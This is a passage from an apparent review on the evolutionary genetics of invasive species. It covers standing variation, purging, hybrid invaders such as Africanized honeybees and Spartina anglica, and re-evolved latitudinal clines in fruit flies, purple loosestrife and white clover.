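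Soviet breeders began growing Sosnowsky's hogweed, a giant relative of the carrot whose sap makes skin burn in sunlight, for animal fodder in the 1940s. They used seed from the northern Caucasus and later from other sources, and the plant escaped from cultivation in several countries. Rysiak, Sowa and colleagues (2026) compared 96 plants in *Genetic Diversity and Population Structure Reveal Post-Introduction Differentiation in Heracleum sosnowskyi*. Plants from Poland were slightly more diverse than native plants, and plants from Lithuania were less diverse. Rysiak and colleagues attribute the diversity of the introduced plants to repeated introductions, which fits this history. The evidence is much weaker for their suggestion that DNA markers found only in Polish plants reflect adaptation. Half of the plants came from Poland and only ten from Georgia, so the Polish sample would probably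 contain more unique markers even without selection.

Separate introductions add the most genetic diversity when their descendants interbreed. In the 2025 review, 61 of the 80 studies that looked for this mixing, called admixture, found it, and Kołodziejczyk and colleagues consider it the main way in which invaders regain diversity. They leave open whether admixture causes success or follows from it. A successful invader spreads until its separate populations meet, so they would mix even if mixing did not benefit them. Researchers could test whether admixture helps by using DNA to date the mixing and the population growth, or by raising mixed and unmixed invaders in a common garden. Crosses with other species, which the next section covers, can also bring in new variants.

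### Variants that arrived and variants that arose later

A population that receives no further immigrants can adapt only with variants that its founders carried or with new mutations. Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the genetic differences between cane toads in wetter eastern Australia and those at the dry western edge of their Australian range. They analysed DNA from 46 Australian toads and 44 native toads from French Guiana. Among 58,987 variable positions, 66 differed between the eastern and western toads by more than the population's history seemed to explain. Of those, 54 also varied among the native toads. Cheung and colleagues conclude that selection in Australia has worked mainly on standing variation, the variants already present in the population.

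They had also expected the toads to reuse variants that distinguish dry coastal sites from rainforest in French Guiana. Of the 71 such variants they found, 43 no longer varied in Australia. Only 13 of the remaining 28 had shifted in the expected direction, about what chance would produce. None of the 71 was among the 66 from Australia. If the Australian toads have adapted to dry country, they seem to have done it with other genes.

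The conclusion about standing variation is probably right, but the 82% figure adds little to the case for selection. In a population less than a century old, nearly all variants came with the founders, whether or not selection favoured them. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge that drift could also have produced the 66 differences as toads repeatedly founded new populations on the way west. Their markers cover only about 0.002% of the genome. The other 12 variants are not good evidence of new mutations, because the study could have missed them in the source populations. A sample of 44 toads has a 41% chance of missing a variant with a frequency of 1%, by the same formula that applies to founders, and the study included no toads from Guyana, another likely source.

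The Asian honeybee is a stronger case because its bottleneck was severe and researchers sampled it as it spread. It appeared in Cairns, in north-eastern Australia, in 2007. *The edge is not like the centre* reports that a single colony, one mated queen and her workers, probably founded the whole population, which now numbers tens of thousands of colonies. Genomes from bees collected over ten years show a steep loss of diversity and signs of selection within the first years. According to the University of Sydney's *Invasive Asian honeybee colony defied genetic bottleneck* (2024), selection acted on variation that arrived with the original bees, not on later mutations. One colony carries more variation than one bee because a queen stores sperm from several males.

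The European green crab shows that one surviving variant can be enough for rapid adaptation. The crab spread along the Pacific coast of North America with low genetic diversity, yet it adapted quickly to cold. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues trace this to an inversion, a reversed stretch of chromosome, which existed in two forms before the crabs arrived. Selection had kept both forms in the population, which makes such variants likely to survive a bottleneck. A group of ten founders will lack a variant with a frequency of 30% in fewer than one in a thousand introductions.

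New mutations usually arise too slowly to help. Suppose a useful mutation arises once in every hundred million gene copies per generation. A population of 10,000 animals has 20,000 copies, so it would wait about 5,000 generations for the mutation to appear, and drift would probably then eliminate it. A population of 100 million insects would produce it twice per generation. New mutations therefore become a realistic source of adaptation only once an invader is very numerous. In the 2025 review, 24 studies identified standing variation as the source of adaptive variants. Four suggested new mutations but did not formally test the idea. Most studies did not identify a source.

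Mobile DNA, or transposable elements, could speed up the supply of new genetic variation. These stretches of DNA can copy or move themselves to new places in the genome, where they sometimes change how nearby genes work. Most insertions are harmful or useless, and selection normally removes them. Selection is weaker after a founding event, so the elements can multiply, as researchers have shown in a fungal pathogen. Only two studies in the review examined these elements in invaders. Both linked some active elements to invasive populations, but it is unknown whether the elements help invaders adapt.

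### Purging harmful variants

Inbreeding is harmful mainly because of recessive variants, which do damage only in individuals with two copies. In a large population, a recessive variant with a frequency of 1% affects one individual in 10,000, so selection removes it very slowly. If one of ten founders carries a single copy, the variant's frequency becomes 5%, and it affects about one in 400 once the population mates at random. Selection can then remove it much faster, which is called purging. Purging works best on variants that kill or sterilise, and mildly harmful ones can still become common by chance.

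Kołodziejczyk and colleagues found only two studies that suggested a build-up of harmful variants in invaders. They treat this as further evidence against the paradox, though they note that few studies have looked for one. One of the two compared five species in the daisy family, and four of them had more harmful variants in the native range. That fits purging, but it also fits simple loss, since founders don't carry most rare variants with them.

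Cincinnati's lizards show no sign of purging. Bode and colleagues counted mutations that disable a gene and found that lizards in Italy had an average of 60 present in two copies, compared with 80 in the 2007 Cincinnati sample and 85 in the 2022 sample. The total number of copies per lizard, including mutations present only once, rose from about 198 to 235, whereas purging would have reduced it. The damage may still be slight, because many of these mutations are probably harmless, given that their average frequency was 69% even in Italy.

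Purging cannot help with the Asian honeybee's most serious inherited problem. A fertilised egg develops into a female only if it has two different versions of one sex-determining gene. With two identical versions, it becomes a male that cannot contribute to the colony. *Serial founder effects slow range expansion in an invasive social insect* (Hagan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports seven versions in Australia, compared with more than 20 in local populations in the native range. If the seven were equally common, a queen's mate would share one of her two versions two times in seven, and half of the eggs he fertilised would then have matching copies. Overall, one fertilised egg in seven, or about 14%, would become such a male.

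*Drones Do Not Drift between Nests in a Wild Population* gives the same figure for Australian colonies, 14%, compared with less than 1% in the native range. The proportion is higher at the edges of the Australian range, where repeated founding makes the versions' frequencies less even. Selection favours rare versions rather than removing bad ones, because every version is harmless unless paired with itself. Hagan and colleagues credit this selection with preserving the versions and evening out their frequencies after the founding. Matching pairs still harm the bees, but the bees have occupied about 10,200 square kilometres.

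## Hybridization as a source of new invasive lineages

An introduced population can also gain variants by hybridization, which is breeding with another species or subspecies (a regional form of a species). The parents have usually evolved separately for a long time, so a cross combines many differences at once. Some combinations are useful, and others leave the offspring weak or sterile.

### How a cross can produce an invader

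Hybrid vigour, or heterosis, arises when a cross hides the harmful recessive variants of both parents. Some of these variants become universal in a species by chance, and two species rarely share the same ones. Suppose ten genes are faulty in one species and ten different genes are faulty in the other. First-generation hybrids inherit a working copy of all 20, so they show no faults. If these hybrids mate with one another, each gene has a one in four chance of being faulty in both copies, so their offspring show five faults on average. Half of the benefit is lost in one generation, but the rest lasts if the population is large and mates at random. Hybrids that reproduce asexually keep the full benefit.

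A cross can also produce descendants that are more extreme than either parent. Geneticists call this transgressive segregation. Suppose four genes affect height, and each copy of a tall variant adds 2 cm to a base of 40 cm. One species has two tall copies of each of the first two genes and none of the last two, and the other species has the reverse. Both species are 48 cm tall, and so are their first-generation hybrids. In the next generation, heights range from 40 to 56 cm, and one plant in 256 has all eight tall copies. If taller plants leave more seed, selection can make 56 cm the normal height, and the change is permanent.

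Hybrids may instead breed with one parent species for generations. The share of foreign DNA halves with each cross, from 50% in the first hybrids to under 2% after five more, but selection can retain a useful gene. Some pests have acquired resistance genes through this process, called introgression.

Many hybrids between plant species are sterile because chromosomes must pair up to make pollen or egg cells, and chromosomes from different species pair badly. If an error in cell division doubles the whole set, every chromosome gains a matching partner and the plant becomes fertile. Each seed then receives a full set from both species, so later generations keep the hybrid combination, including its vigour.

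### The spread of Africanized honeybees

Colonists brought European honeybees to the Americas from the 1600s onwards, but the bees produced little honey in tropical Brazil. *The African Honey Bee* (Schneider, DeGrandi-Hoffman and Smith, 2004) reports that the geneticist Warwick Kerr went to Africa in 1956 to collect queens of *Apis mellifera scutellata*, a subspecies from the south and east of the continent. Only 47 queens survived the move to Brazil, 46 of them from Pretoria. In 1957 some escaped from the breeding programme with their swarms, and *Signals of Ancestry-Specific Selection in Gentle Africanized Honey Bees* (Genetti and Corbett-Detig, 2025) puts their number at 26. People also distributed African queens within Brazil, which helped the population to establish.

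The descendants of these bees interbred with European bees and spread 300–500 km a year (Calfee, Agra and colleagues, 2020, *Selection and hybridization shaped the rapid spread of African honey bee ancestry*). They reached south Texas in 1990 and colonised 17 countries within 50 years. Their advance then slowed, though by 2012 they had appeared in nine southern US states, according to the University of Florida's agricultural institute, UF/IFAS.

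Several traits spread with them. Africanized colonies react to disturbance faster than European ones, sting more and chase intruders farther. They also collect more pollen and devote two to four times as much comb to rearing young. They can multiply 16-fold in a year in the American tropics, compared with three- to sixfold at most for wild European colonies in temperate areas. The bees are smaller, abandon their nests more readily, and better tolerate several pesticides and the parasitic mite *Varroa*.

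The invasion front consisted mainly of swarms descended from African queens. More than 97% of the wild colonies sampled in Brazil, Venezuela, Honduras and Mexico had African mitochondrial DNA, which bees inherit only from their mothers. Biologists had first assumed that the invader was a thorough mixture, created as African drones (males) mated with European queens. In the rest of the genome, European variants rarely exceeded 30–35%. West European variants had about the same frequency from Brazil to Mexico, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that the bees acquired them early, in Brazil, before spreading north.

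### African ancestry at the two edges

Calfee and colleagues analysed the genomes of 313 bees from California and Argentina, where the northern and southern advances have stalled. African ancestry declines gradually with latitude in both places. They defined the centre of each decline as the latitude where African ancestry falls to half the 84% found in Brazil.

| | California | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
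| Highest African ancestry in the sample | 42% | 77% |
| Lowest African ancestry in the sample | about 0% | under 5% |
| Centre of the decline | 32.72° N | 32.26° S |

The centres of the two declines in African ancestry differ by only about 50 km in their distance from the equator, although the northern bees had travelled more than five times as far to reach theirs. If African ancestry had simply decreased with distance from Brazil, the centres would not be at such similar latitudes. Climate is the most likely barrier, because Africanized bees from the tropics survive winter poorly. The California samples come only from beyond the centre of the northern decline, so its full shape is uncertain.

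Many genes of small effect seem to set the limit, because in Argentina even the gene variants whose frequency changed most abruptly shifted from African to European over about 555 km. Wings also get shorter towards the equator, and are about 8% shorter in bees of fully African ancestry than in bees of fully European ancestry. Ancestry may not explain all of this difference, because wild bees in California already had longer wings further north before the Africanized bees arrived.

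### Why African ancestry won in the tropics

One explanation is selection for African genes. Calfee and colleagues looked for stretches of DNA with more African ancestry than chance would produce. Neighbouring populations descend from the same moving front, so a chance event there can raise African ancestry in all of them. The researchers therefore simulated 100,000 positions that drifted together in this way without selection, and compared the real genomes with them. In 13 regions African ancestry was unusually high on both continents, and 11 of these lay close together on chromosome 1. Two of the genes in these regions had appeared in earlier studies of *Varroa*.

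No region of the genome had unusually high European ancestry on both continents, though one stretch of chromosome 11 did in South America. Calfee and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that European ancestry, or mixing itself, contributed broadly to the invasion. This famous hybrid invader may therefore be mainly an African subspecies that absorbed some European genes as it displaced its rivals. The method cannot exclude the possibility that mixing gave a small benefit spread across the whole genome, because it detects only stretches that differ from the average.

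African ancestry could also have replaced European ancestry through differences in mating and nest takeover, even if African workers were no better at surviving. African colonies produce proportionately more drones, some of which move into European colonies and may suppress drone production there. Queens with African fathers develop faster and kill more of their rivals when a colony replaces its queen. Small African swarms also invade European colonies and replace the queen. Estimates of the share of colonies taken over this way each year range from 5% in Venezuela to as many as 40% in parts of Mexico.

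Schneider and colleagues consider only the numerical advantage of African drones conclusively demonstrated. The experiments on queens mostly used colonies with two kinds of father, far fewer than in a normal colony, and identified queens by colour. These mechanisms are also not alternatives to selection, because selection favours genes that help a drone find a mate or a queen win a fight.

Some researchers have proposed that hybrids do worse than either parent. This would also remove European ancestry, and it would mean that hybridization slowed the invasion. Hybrid workers have lower metabolic rates than African bees and less symmetrical wings. But European variants have persisted for decades at low levels, and nobody has followed hybrid colonies for long enough to settle the question.

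Climate can explain where Africanized bees stopped spreading and part of why they replaced European bees, which are poorly suited to the tropics. In 2003 they were still absent from the south-eastern United States, which is warm enough for them, but heavy rainfall may have kept them out. *Varroa* mites also helped them spread in Texas and Arizona by killing wild European colonies during the 1990s.

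### The gentle bees of Puerto Rico

Africanized bees reached Puerto Rico in about 1994, and early reports described them as highly aggressive. By 2006, some colonies there were nearly as docile as European ones. *Gentle Africanized bees on an oceanic island* reports that these docile bees still had the short wings and mite resistance of Africanized bees elsewhere, so they had lost much of the aggression that usually accompanies those traits.

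Selection by people is a plausible cause of the bees' gentleness, because the government planned to eliminate aggressive hives soon after the bees arrived. Early reports of aggression count against the alternative that the founders happened to be unusually gentle. *A soft selective sweep during rapid evolution of gentle behaviour* attributes the change to selection on standing variation at many places in the genome.

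Genetti and Corbett-Detig reanalysed the same bees with a method that traces the ancestry of each stretch of DNA. The 30 Puerto Rican bees averaged about 65% European ancestry, compared with 47% in 25 bees from Mesoamerica. Selection appears to have favoured European DNA in 14 regions and African DNA in seven. Two of the 14 lie near genes for receptors that nerve cells use to communicate.

Only one region matched the earlier scan. Genetti and Corbett-Detig reasonably argue that the two methods detect different patterns, but so little agreement leaves it uncertain which genes were involved. A region near a nerve-cell gene may also contain other genes that selection favoured for unrelated reasons. The result is still good evidence that crossing gave the island's bees useful variation, although that variation made them easier for people to live with, not necessarily more invasive.

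Africanized bees have also diverged in Mexico. *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico* (2025) reports that honeybees there differ more from African bees than west European bees do, and suggests a founder effect in Brazil as the cause. That explanation fits poorly with the high diversity that Calfee and colleagues found within the African part of the genome.

### A cordgrass that doubled its chromosomes

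*Spartina anglica*, a cordgrass of salt marshes, is a much clearer case of hybridization producing a new invader. The North American cordgrass *S. alterniflora* probably reached Britain as seed in ships' ballast in the early 19th century. It crossed with the native *S. maritima* to produce a largely infertile hybrid, which botanists first collected near Southampton in 1870. *Differential outcomes of novel plant-herbivore associations* dates the first record of fertile plants, at nearby Lymington, to 1892. The hybrid has 62 chromosomes and the fertile plants have 120–122, so the whole set of chromosomes had doubled.

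The new species quickly colonised the British coast, and people have since introduced it to Asia, Australia, New Zealand and North America. It spread with very little genetic variation. *When Genetic Diversity Is Low* found almost none among plants from the Wadden Sea, on the North Sea coast, and attributes this to a genetic bottleneck when the species originated and to spread mainly by vegetative growth.

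The same two parents also crossed in southern France, but according to *Nucleolar dominance arises in Spartina homoploid hybrids and persists after allopolyploidization*, no fertile species is known to have come from that hybrid. The contrast suggests that genome doubling was the decisive step, but the comparison includes only one success and one failure. *S. alterniflora* also became invasive without hybridizing, and covered 68,000 hectares in China by 2023.

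The genome of *S. anglica* may help explain why it thrives in salty, waterlogged mud. Payet, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *The saltmarsh cordgrass Spartina anglica has novel genomic features*, found extra copies of genes for making sucrose and for detoxifying heavy metals. They also found a piece of mobile DNA that increases the activity of a gene for making DMSP, a compound that helps the plant cope with salt. But they compared its gene copies with those of maize, banana and three wild grasses, not the two parents, so some of the extra copies may be older than the hybrid.

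### Are hybrids better invaders?

Experiments on particular hybrids give mixed results. Parepa, Fischer and colleagues (2014) grew Japanese knotweed, giant knotweed and their hybrid among native European plants, and found that the hybrid competed better than its parents and suppressed the natives more (*Hybridization increases invasive knotweed success*). In variable-leaf watermilfoil, a water plant, hybrids were larger than one of the two introduced parental lineages but not the other (*Hybridization, cryptic diversity, and invasiveness in introduced variable-leaf watermilfoil*). A hybrid bur-marigold in Europe is less competitive than its invasive American parent (*Plant Invasion Research in Russia*). Dormontt, Prentis and colleagues (2017) concluded that crossing with a native relative probably did not help an invasive *Senecio* in Australia (*Occasional hybridization between a native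 and invasive Senecio species in Australia*).

In the main meta-analysis, *Hybridisation is associated with increased fecundity and size in invasive taxa*, Hovick and Whitney (2014) identified 72 hybrid systems that researchers had linked to invasiveness. Wild hybrids were larger and more fertile than their parents in the experiments they could combine.

This comparison has a serious weakness, because people tend to notice only the hybrids that succeed. If 1,000 crosses occur and only ten survive and spread, every hybrid a botanist collects will be vigorous even though most crosses failed. Hybrids bred by researchers avoid much of this bias, and in the same meta-analysis they did not consistently differ from their parents in size, fertility or survival. That result is especially informative because the candidate systems were already reputed to be invasive.

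Among the artificial hybrids, fertility rose with each generation while survival fell. Hovick and Whitney infer that selection shapes hybrids over time, and they consider the hypothesis that hybridization promotes invasiveness supported overall. Their evidence better fits the narrower claim that crossing seldom creates a superior invader immediately but sometimes supplies variation from which selection can produce one. Most of the evidence comes from plants, so even this claim may not extend to animals.

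The animal cases are less direct. Bighead and silver carp were breeding in several states of the Mississippi basin by the early 1990s, but biologists did not find hybrids until the end of that decade. *Resolving the genetic paradox of invasions* argues that crossing probably helped the invasion. Given the dates, crossing may have helped the fish spread, but it is unlikely to explain how they became established.

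The fall armyworm, a moth whose caterpillars damage maize, has two strains, one preferring maize and the other rice and pasture grasses. Most invasive moths combine mitochondrial DNA of the rice strain with a chromosome marker of the maize strain, which suggests that they are hybrids. *Two host‐plant strains in the fall armyworm* notes that laboratory crosses between maize-strain females and rice-strain males have severely reduced fertility. The invaders' mitochondrial DNA points to the reverse cross, with rice-strain mothers, so this finding does not rule out a hybrid origin. But the moths mostly attack the crops that the maize strain prefers, and in Ghana and Togo they are almost absent from rice, so crossing does not seem to have widened their diet.

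## Latitudinal clines and life histories that re-evolve in introduced species

Wild honeybees in California had longer wings further north even before Africanized bees arrived. This is a cline, a gradual change in a trait along a geographic gradient. Clines are common because temperature and the length of the growing season also change gradually with latitude. Some introduced species have formed the clines of their native range again on a new continent, a few of them within decades.

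### Why a matching cline points to selection

Genetic drift can produce clines as well as selection. If a plant spreads north from one port and a few members of each population found the next, chance genetic changes can add up along the route until northern plants differ from southern ones. A cline produced by drift would slope the same way as the native one about half the time, so a match in direction on one new continent is weak evidence of selection. Drift is a much less likely explanation if the clines also match in steepness, or if they match in direction on several continents.

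Mixed introductions are a more serious alternative explanation. Suppose a plant flowers after 110 days in Spain and 80 days in Sweden. If settlers take Spanish seed to Georgia and Swedish seed to Ontario, the plant will show its native cline in North America from the first summer, without having evolved there. Biologists call this climate matching.

Climate matching requires introductions from several latitudes, so it cannot explain a cline in a species that arrived from one source. It would produce the cline on arrival, whereas selection takes generations. It should also give northern populations northern ancestry across the whole genome, even in genes unrelated to flowering.

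### A fruit fly in North and South America

In its native range, from North Africa to southern Scandinavia, the fruit fly *Drosophila subobscura* has longer wings further north. Biologists first found it in South America in 1978 and in North America in 1982. *A Time Series of Evolution in Action* (Gilchrist, Huey and colleagues, 2004) reports genetic evidence that both American populations came from the same founding stock, probably from the Mediterranean coast. Surveys about a decade after the introductions found no cline in wing size on either continent, so climate matching is unlikely to explain any cline that appeared later.

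Huey, Gilchrist and colleagues (2000), in *Rapid Evolution of a Geographic Cline in Size in an Introduced Fly*, looked again after two decades. They collected flies at 11 sites from California to British Columbia and at 10 sites from Spain to Denmark. They kept all the stocks at 20 °C for five or six generations to remove plasticity and maternal effects, then measured the wings of about 20 flies of each sex from each site. Among females, wing length increased by about 0.20% per degree of latitude in North America and 0.18% in Europe, and the difference was well within sampling error. Females from the northernmost North American site therefore had wings about 3% longer than those from the southernmost. In North American males the cline was less than a third as steep as in European males.

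The change was fast, but one widely quoted rate is almost certainly wrong. Huey and colleagues gave 0.22 haldanes, where one haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. At the five generations a year they assumed, northern and southern females would have ended up about 20 standard deviations apart after 18 years. That is incompatible with a 3% difference that explained only 14% of the variation in wing length. The 2004 paper gives 0.005 to 0.014 haldanes for North American females, depending on the part of the wing, which implies a gap of roughly 0.5 to 1.25 standard deviations. This is slower per generation than most of the changes in *Polygonum cespitosum*, but the flies changed quickly in calendar time because they breed so often.

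In 1999, Gilchrist and colleagues collected flies at ten sites in Chile spanning 13° of latitude. The females there had also evolved a size cline about as steep as the European one. The male clines in both North and South America were positive but not statistically significant, perhaps because selection is weaker on males or because females prefer males of the original size.

The wings lengthened differently in different places. The table shows how much longer each part of the female wing became per degree of latitude. The inner and outer parts are two segments of one long vein.

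| Part of the wing | Europe | North America | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner part | 0.3% | 0.1% (not significant) | 0.3% |
| Outer part | 0.1% (not significant) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Width | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The evidence for this difference is good but weaker than it first appeared. The earlier study treated each fly as a separate data point and found a highly significant difference between Europe and North America. The later study used only the average of each population, which is safer because flies from one site are related. It found no significant difference between continents in either part of the vein alone, but a combined measure of wing shape still differed significantly.

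The cause is probably temperature. Chile's coast is colder than Europe or western North America at the same latitude, and its wing cline lies about 6° closer to the equator. If the flies were responding to day length, which depends only on latitude and date, the clines would fall at the same latitudes. Chilean flies are larger than North American ones even after adjusting for temperature. Gilchrist and colleagues suggest that this is because Chilean flies face less competition, since five closely related species already lived in North America and none in Chile. Nobody knows why larger flies do better in the cold. The usual explanation, that large bodies lose heat more slowly, does not work for animals that weigh less than a few milligrams.

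### Chromosome inversions and egg-laying in the same fly

In the Americas, the fly's chromosomes changed sooner than its wings. *D. subobscura* has many chromosomal inversions like the one that helped the green crab adapt to cold, and their frequencies vary with latitude in Europe. Within a few years of the introductions, similar clines had formed in the Americas. Most ran in the same direction as the European ones but were less steep.

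Later work links the inversions more directly to temperature. The University of Washington's *Evolution of Old World fruit flies on three continents mirrors climate change* (2006) reports genetic change that accompanied warming in Europe, North America and South America. *The Cyclically Seasonal Drosophila subobscura Inversion O7 Originated From Fragile Genomic Sites* cites evidence that inversion frequencies also shift with the seasons and during a heatwave. Founder effects cannot explain a change that repeats every year, so the seasonal pattern is good evidence of selection.

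The two American introductions are not fully independent trials, because both populations began with the same inversions. They show that selection can produce the same result twice from one starting point, but another group of founders might have evolved differently.

Introduced flies have also changed in their life history, the schedule on which an organism grows, reproduces and dies. *Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* describes a test in which females chose where to lay eggs. Introduced flies did better because they laid more eggs, while their ability to learn was similar to that of native flies. Higher fertility would help an invader, but no cline supports this difference between ranges. The introduced populations descend from a small number of colonists that may simply have been unusually fertile.

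### Purple loosestrife: flowering early or growing large

Purple loosestrife, a European wetland plant, has to decide its schedule every summer. A plant that delays flowering can grow larger and carry more seed, but it may run out of season. In a simple model, a plant grows at a steady rate until it flowers on day t, and then makes seed at a rate proportional to its size until the season ends on day T. Its seed output is proportional to

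t × (T − t)

which is highest when t is half of T. Montague, Barrett and Eckert (2008), in *Re-establishment of clinal variation in flowering time among introduced populations*, studied 25 populations between Maryland and Ontario, where the growing season lasts from 256 days in the south to 138 in the north. The model's best flowering dates are day 128 in the south and day 69 in the north. A plant that waited until day 128 in the north would have ten days left and would make only 27% as much seed as one that flowered on day 69.

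The field results fit this pattern, though the spread was narrower. Average flowering time in each population fell between 81 and 120 days after the start of the growing season, and populations at higher latitudes flowered sooner. Northern plants did not flower on earlier calendar dates, because their season also starts later. They were shorter when they flowered, and a stem in the northernmost populations made about a tenth as much seed as one in the southernmost.

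Montague and colleagues then grew 1,448 seedlings from the same populations in one glasshouse. The cline persisted, with northern plants again flowering earlier and at a smaller size. Plants took from 78 to 115 days to flower. The seed came straight from the field, so maternal effects could have contributed, but seed weight did not vary with latitude. They also raised 20 of the populations in another glasshouse, cut back plants from 13 of them, and moved those plants to a field in southern Ontario the next year. The cline in flowering time was still strong, long after maternal effects would usually have faded.

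Plasticity works against this cline. Loosestrife flowers later in cool summers, so a plant with unchanged genes would tend to flower later in the north, where it needs to flower earlier.

Early flowering does not necessarily make a plant small. In the field, populations that flowered earlier were clearly smaller, with a correlation of 0.60 between flowering time and height. In the glasshouse the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Cold northern springs probably stunt plants before they flower, which would explain part of the link in the field. But the two correlations did not differ significantly, so some genetic trade-off between early flowering and size remains possible. In the field, taller plants made more seed whatever their flowering date, and the date made no difference to seed production among plants of the same height.

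The native range has the same cline. *Testing a General Theory for Optimal Flowering Time in Deciduous Perennial Plants* uses data from 15 Swedish populations grown together in one garden and notes that flowering time varies with latitude in both Sweden and North America. Climate matching could still have contributed, because people brought loosestrife to North America many times. But nearly all specimens collected before 1880 came from the north-eastern United States, and the plant then spread south to the coastal plain by the 1940s and north into central Canada by the 1980s. *Effects of admixture in native and invasive populations of Lythrum salicaria* describes the eastern invasion front as admixed, so selection probably acted on a mixture of European lineages.

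### What early flowering is worth

Montague and colleagues acknowledged that only transplants could prove selection had shaped the cline. In *Rapid Adaptation to Climate Facilitates Range Expansion of an Invasive Plant*, Colautti and Barrett (2013) planted loosestrife in three gardens along a line of about 1,000 km, choosing sites to cover the full range of season lengths in eastern North America.

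Selection favored early flowering at the northern site, where early plants had the most offspring. Kim Luke, writing for the University of Toronto, explains that late plants there began to reproduce near the end of the season, when pollinators were scarce and frost could damage the flowers. Further south, plants that flowered later grew larger and made more seed. Colautti and Barrett found that early flowering reduced fitness by a factor of three in southern environments, much more than the 21% the simple model predicts for a plant that flowers on day 69 of a 256-day season. The model assumes steady growth, but a real plant probably grows faster as it adds leaves, so each extra week of growth adds more.

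At the northern front, loosestrife gained at least as much from flowering early as from escaping enemies and from evolving greater competitive ability, even though Blossey and Nötzold had used it as their example of the last of these.

### Measuring evolution in pressed plants

Herbarium specimens can show when the loosestrife cline formed, but only if researchers allow for the weather in which each plant grew. Wu and Colautti (2022), in *Evidence for continent-wide convergent evolution and stasis*, used more than 12 million temperature records to reconstruct the growing conditions of 3,429 loosestrife specimens with known places and dates of collection. They then predicted by computer how each plant would have developed under uniform conditions, and checked the method against three real gardens spanning 10° of latitude. Queen's University's *Rapid evolution has limits, and knowing this can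 help with conservation* calls the method a "virtual common garden".

Earlier flowering evolved repeatedly in places with short growing seasons during the first century of the invasion. This makes climate matching a less plausible explanation, because it would require a suitable introduction in each of these regions. The method assumes that temperature affected the old plants in the same way as it affects living ones, which garden experiments can't test because the old plants are dead.

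After about a century, evolution slowed almost to a halt. The populations may have reached the best flowering time for their sites, or they may have run short of useful variation. The second seems less likely, because studies cited by Montague and colleagues found considerable inherited variation in flowering time within loosestrife populations, including introduced ones. A genetic trade-off between flowering time and size could also have stopped further change, but the glasshouse evidence for one is weak.

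### Large blocks of genes in ragweed and white clover

Common ragweed also seems to have evolved a new flowering schedule in Europe. *Large haploblocks underlie rapid adaptation in the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia* analyzes 985 images of specimens collected since 1830. In northern Europe, recent plants were more likely to be in flower than older ones, and across Europe, recent plants were more likely to bear fruit late in the season. The analysis does not correct for weather, but separate common-garden experiments also found that northern populations evolved earlier flowering.

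The haploblocks in the title are long stretches of DNA that parents usually pass on whole. Many are probably inversions, which largely prevent the two versions of a stretch from exchanging pieces. This can help a population adapt while it receives pollen from elsewhere. Suppose plants in a cold region need particular variants of three genes. If the genes lie on different chromosomes, a hybrid of a local plant and an outsider passes all three variants to one in eight of its offspring. If they lie in one inversion, the hybrid passes all three to half of its offspring.

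Battlay, Hendrickson and colleagues (2025), in *Haploblocks contribute to parallel climate adaptation following global invasion*, tested in white clover whether such blocks repeat across continents. They sequenced 2,660 plants from the native range in Europe and western Asia, from five introduced regions, and from farm varieties. They found five blocks containing between 152 and 1,014 genes each. Both versions of every block occur in nearly all populations, so the variation existed before people moved the plant. The blocks make up less than 2% of the genome but contain 14.8% of the segments that appear to have adapted to climate, and 29% of those that appear to have done so in more than one region.

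To measure the blocks' effect on fitness, Battlay and colleagues planted clover from the same 96 populations in gardens in Sweden, southern France, Ontario and Louisiana, and identified the blocks in 569 plants. Plants with one version of a block on chromosome 13 made more seed in both European gardens, while plants with the other version made more in both North American gardens. This was the clearest result and is strong evidence of selection, but the difference is between continents and does not follow a gradient from cold to warm.

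Two other blocks fit a climate gradient better, but the evidence is weaker. One version of a block on chromosome 9 did better in the colder garden on each continent, a borderline significant result (P = 0.05). Plants with two copies of one version of a chromosome 7 block had 92% greater first-year survival in Ontario, but none of them survived their first year in Louisiana. Few plants carried two copies, though, and the result just misses significance (P = 0.059).

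In clover, too, mixed introductions could have produced part of what looks like an evolved cline. Populations in southern North America most resemble Spanish clover, and those in the north resemble French and British clover. The genome scans for climate adaptation correct for overall ancestry. The garden experiments show which versions selection favours today, but not whether selection created the gradient or has maintained one that arrived with the colonists.

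### Which traits repeat, and which genes

The direction of change in size and flowering time seems fairly predictable where climate clearly favours one direction. Female flies evolved larger wings towards both poles, and loosestrife evolved earlier flowering wherever seasons were short. In *Evolution under changing climates*, Alexander (2013) reports that another introduced plant has flowering clines that mirror those of its native range. Researchers may be more likely to look for clines in species that already have them, and to publish when they find them, so these cases cannot show how often introduced species fail to re-evolve a cline.

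The details of a trait evolve less predictably than the trait as a whole. The flies' wings lengthened in different parts on different continents, and males lagged behind females. In *Predictable phenotypic, but not karyotypic, evolution of populations with contrasting initial history*, laboratory populations of the same fly also converged in traits but not in chromosomal inversions.

Segments of the clover genome that appear to have adapted to climate overlapped between regions more often than chance would predict. But when Battlay and colleagues compared each introduced region with the native range, no segment stood out in all five comparisons, and only 27, or 1.6% of those that stood out in any comparison, stood out in four. These scans detect variants with large effects more easily than variants with small ones, so they may exaggerate the importance of the blocks.

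Whether different introduced populations adapt through the same genes probably depends on which variants their founders carried. Clover went through no severe bottleneck and carried both versions of its blocks almost everywhere it was introduced, and both American fly populations inherited the same inversions. Australia's cane toads had lost most of the native variants linked to dry sites, and they seem to have adapted with other genes. A biologist can therefore make a reasonable guess from a new region's climate about how flowering time will change there, but needs the founders' genomes to guess which genes will change it.

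Even predictable traits may change only within limits. Alexander found that some introduced populations had evolved more extreme development times than any population in Europe, and lived in more extreme climates. But none had development times or climates outside those found across the whole native range.

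## Niche shifts: invaders outside the climate of their native range

Alexander's plant stayed within the climates of its native range even though its development evolved quickly. Other invaders live in climates they do not occupy at home, which ecologists call a niche shift. A niche shift does not prove that the invader has adapted. A species can enter a new climate without any genetic change, because it may tolerate more climates than it occupies at home.

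### Tolerable climates and occupied climates

The fundamental niche of a species is the set of physical conditions in which its populations can sustain themselves. The realized niche is the set of conditions in which it actually lives, and it is usually smaller. Competitors exclude a species from some suitable places, and seas or mountains keep it out of others. Some conditions it could tolerate may not exist in its native region at all.

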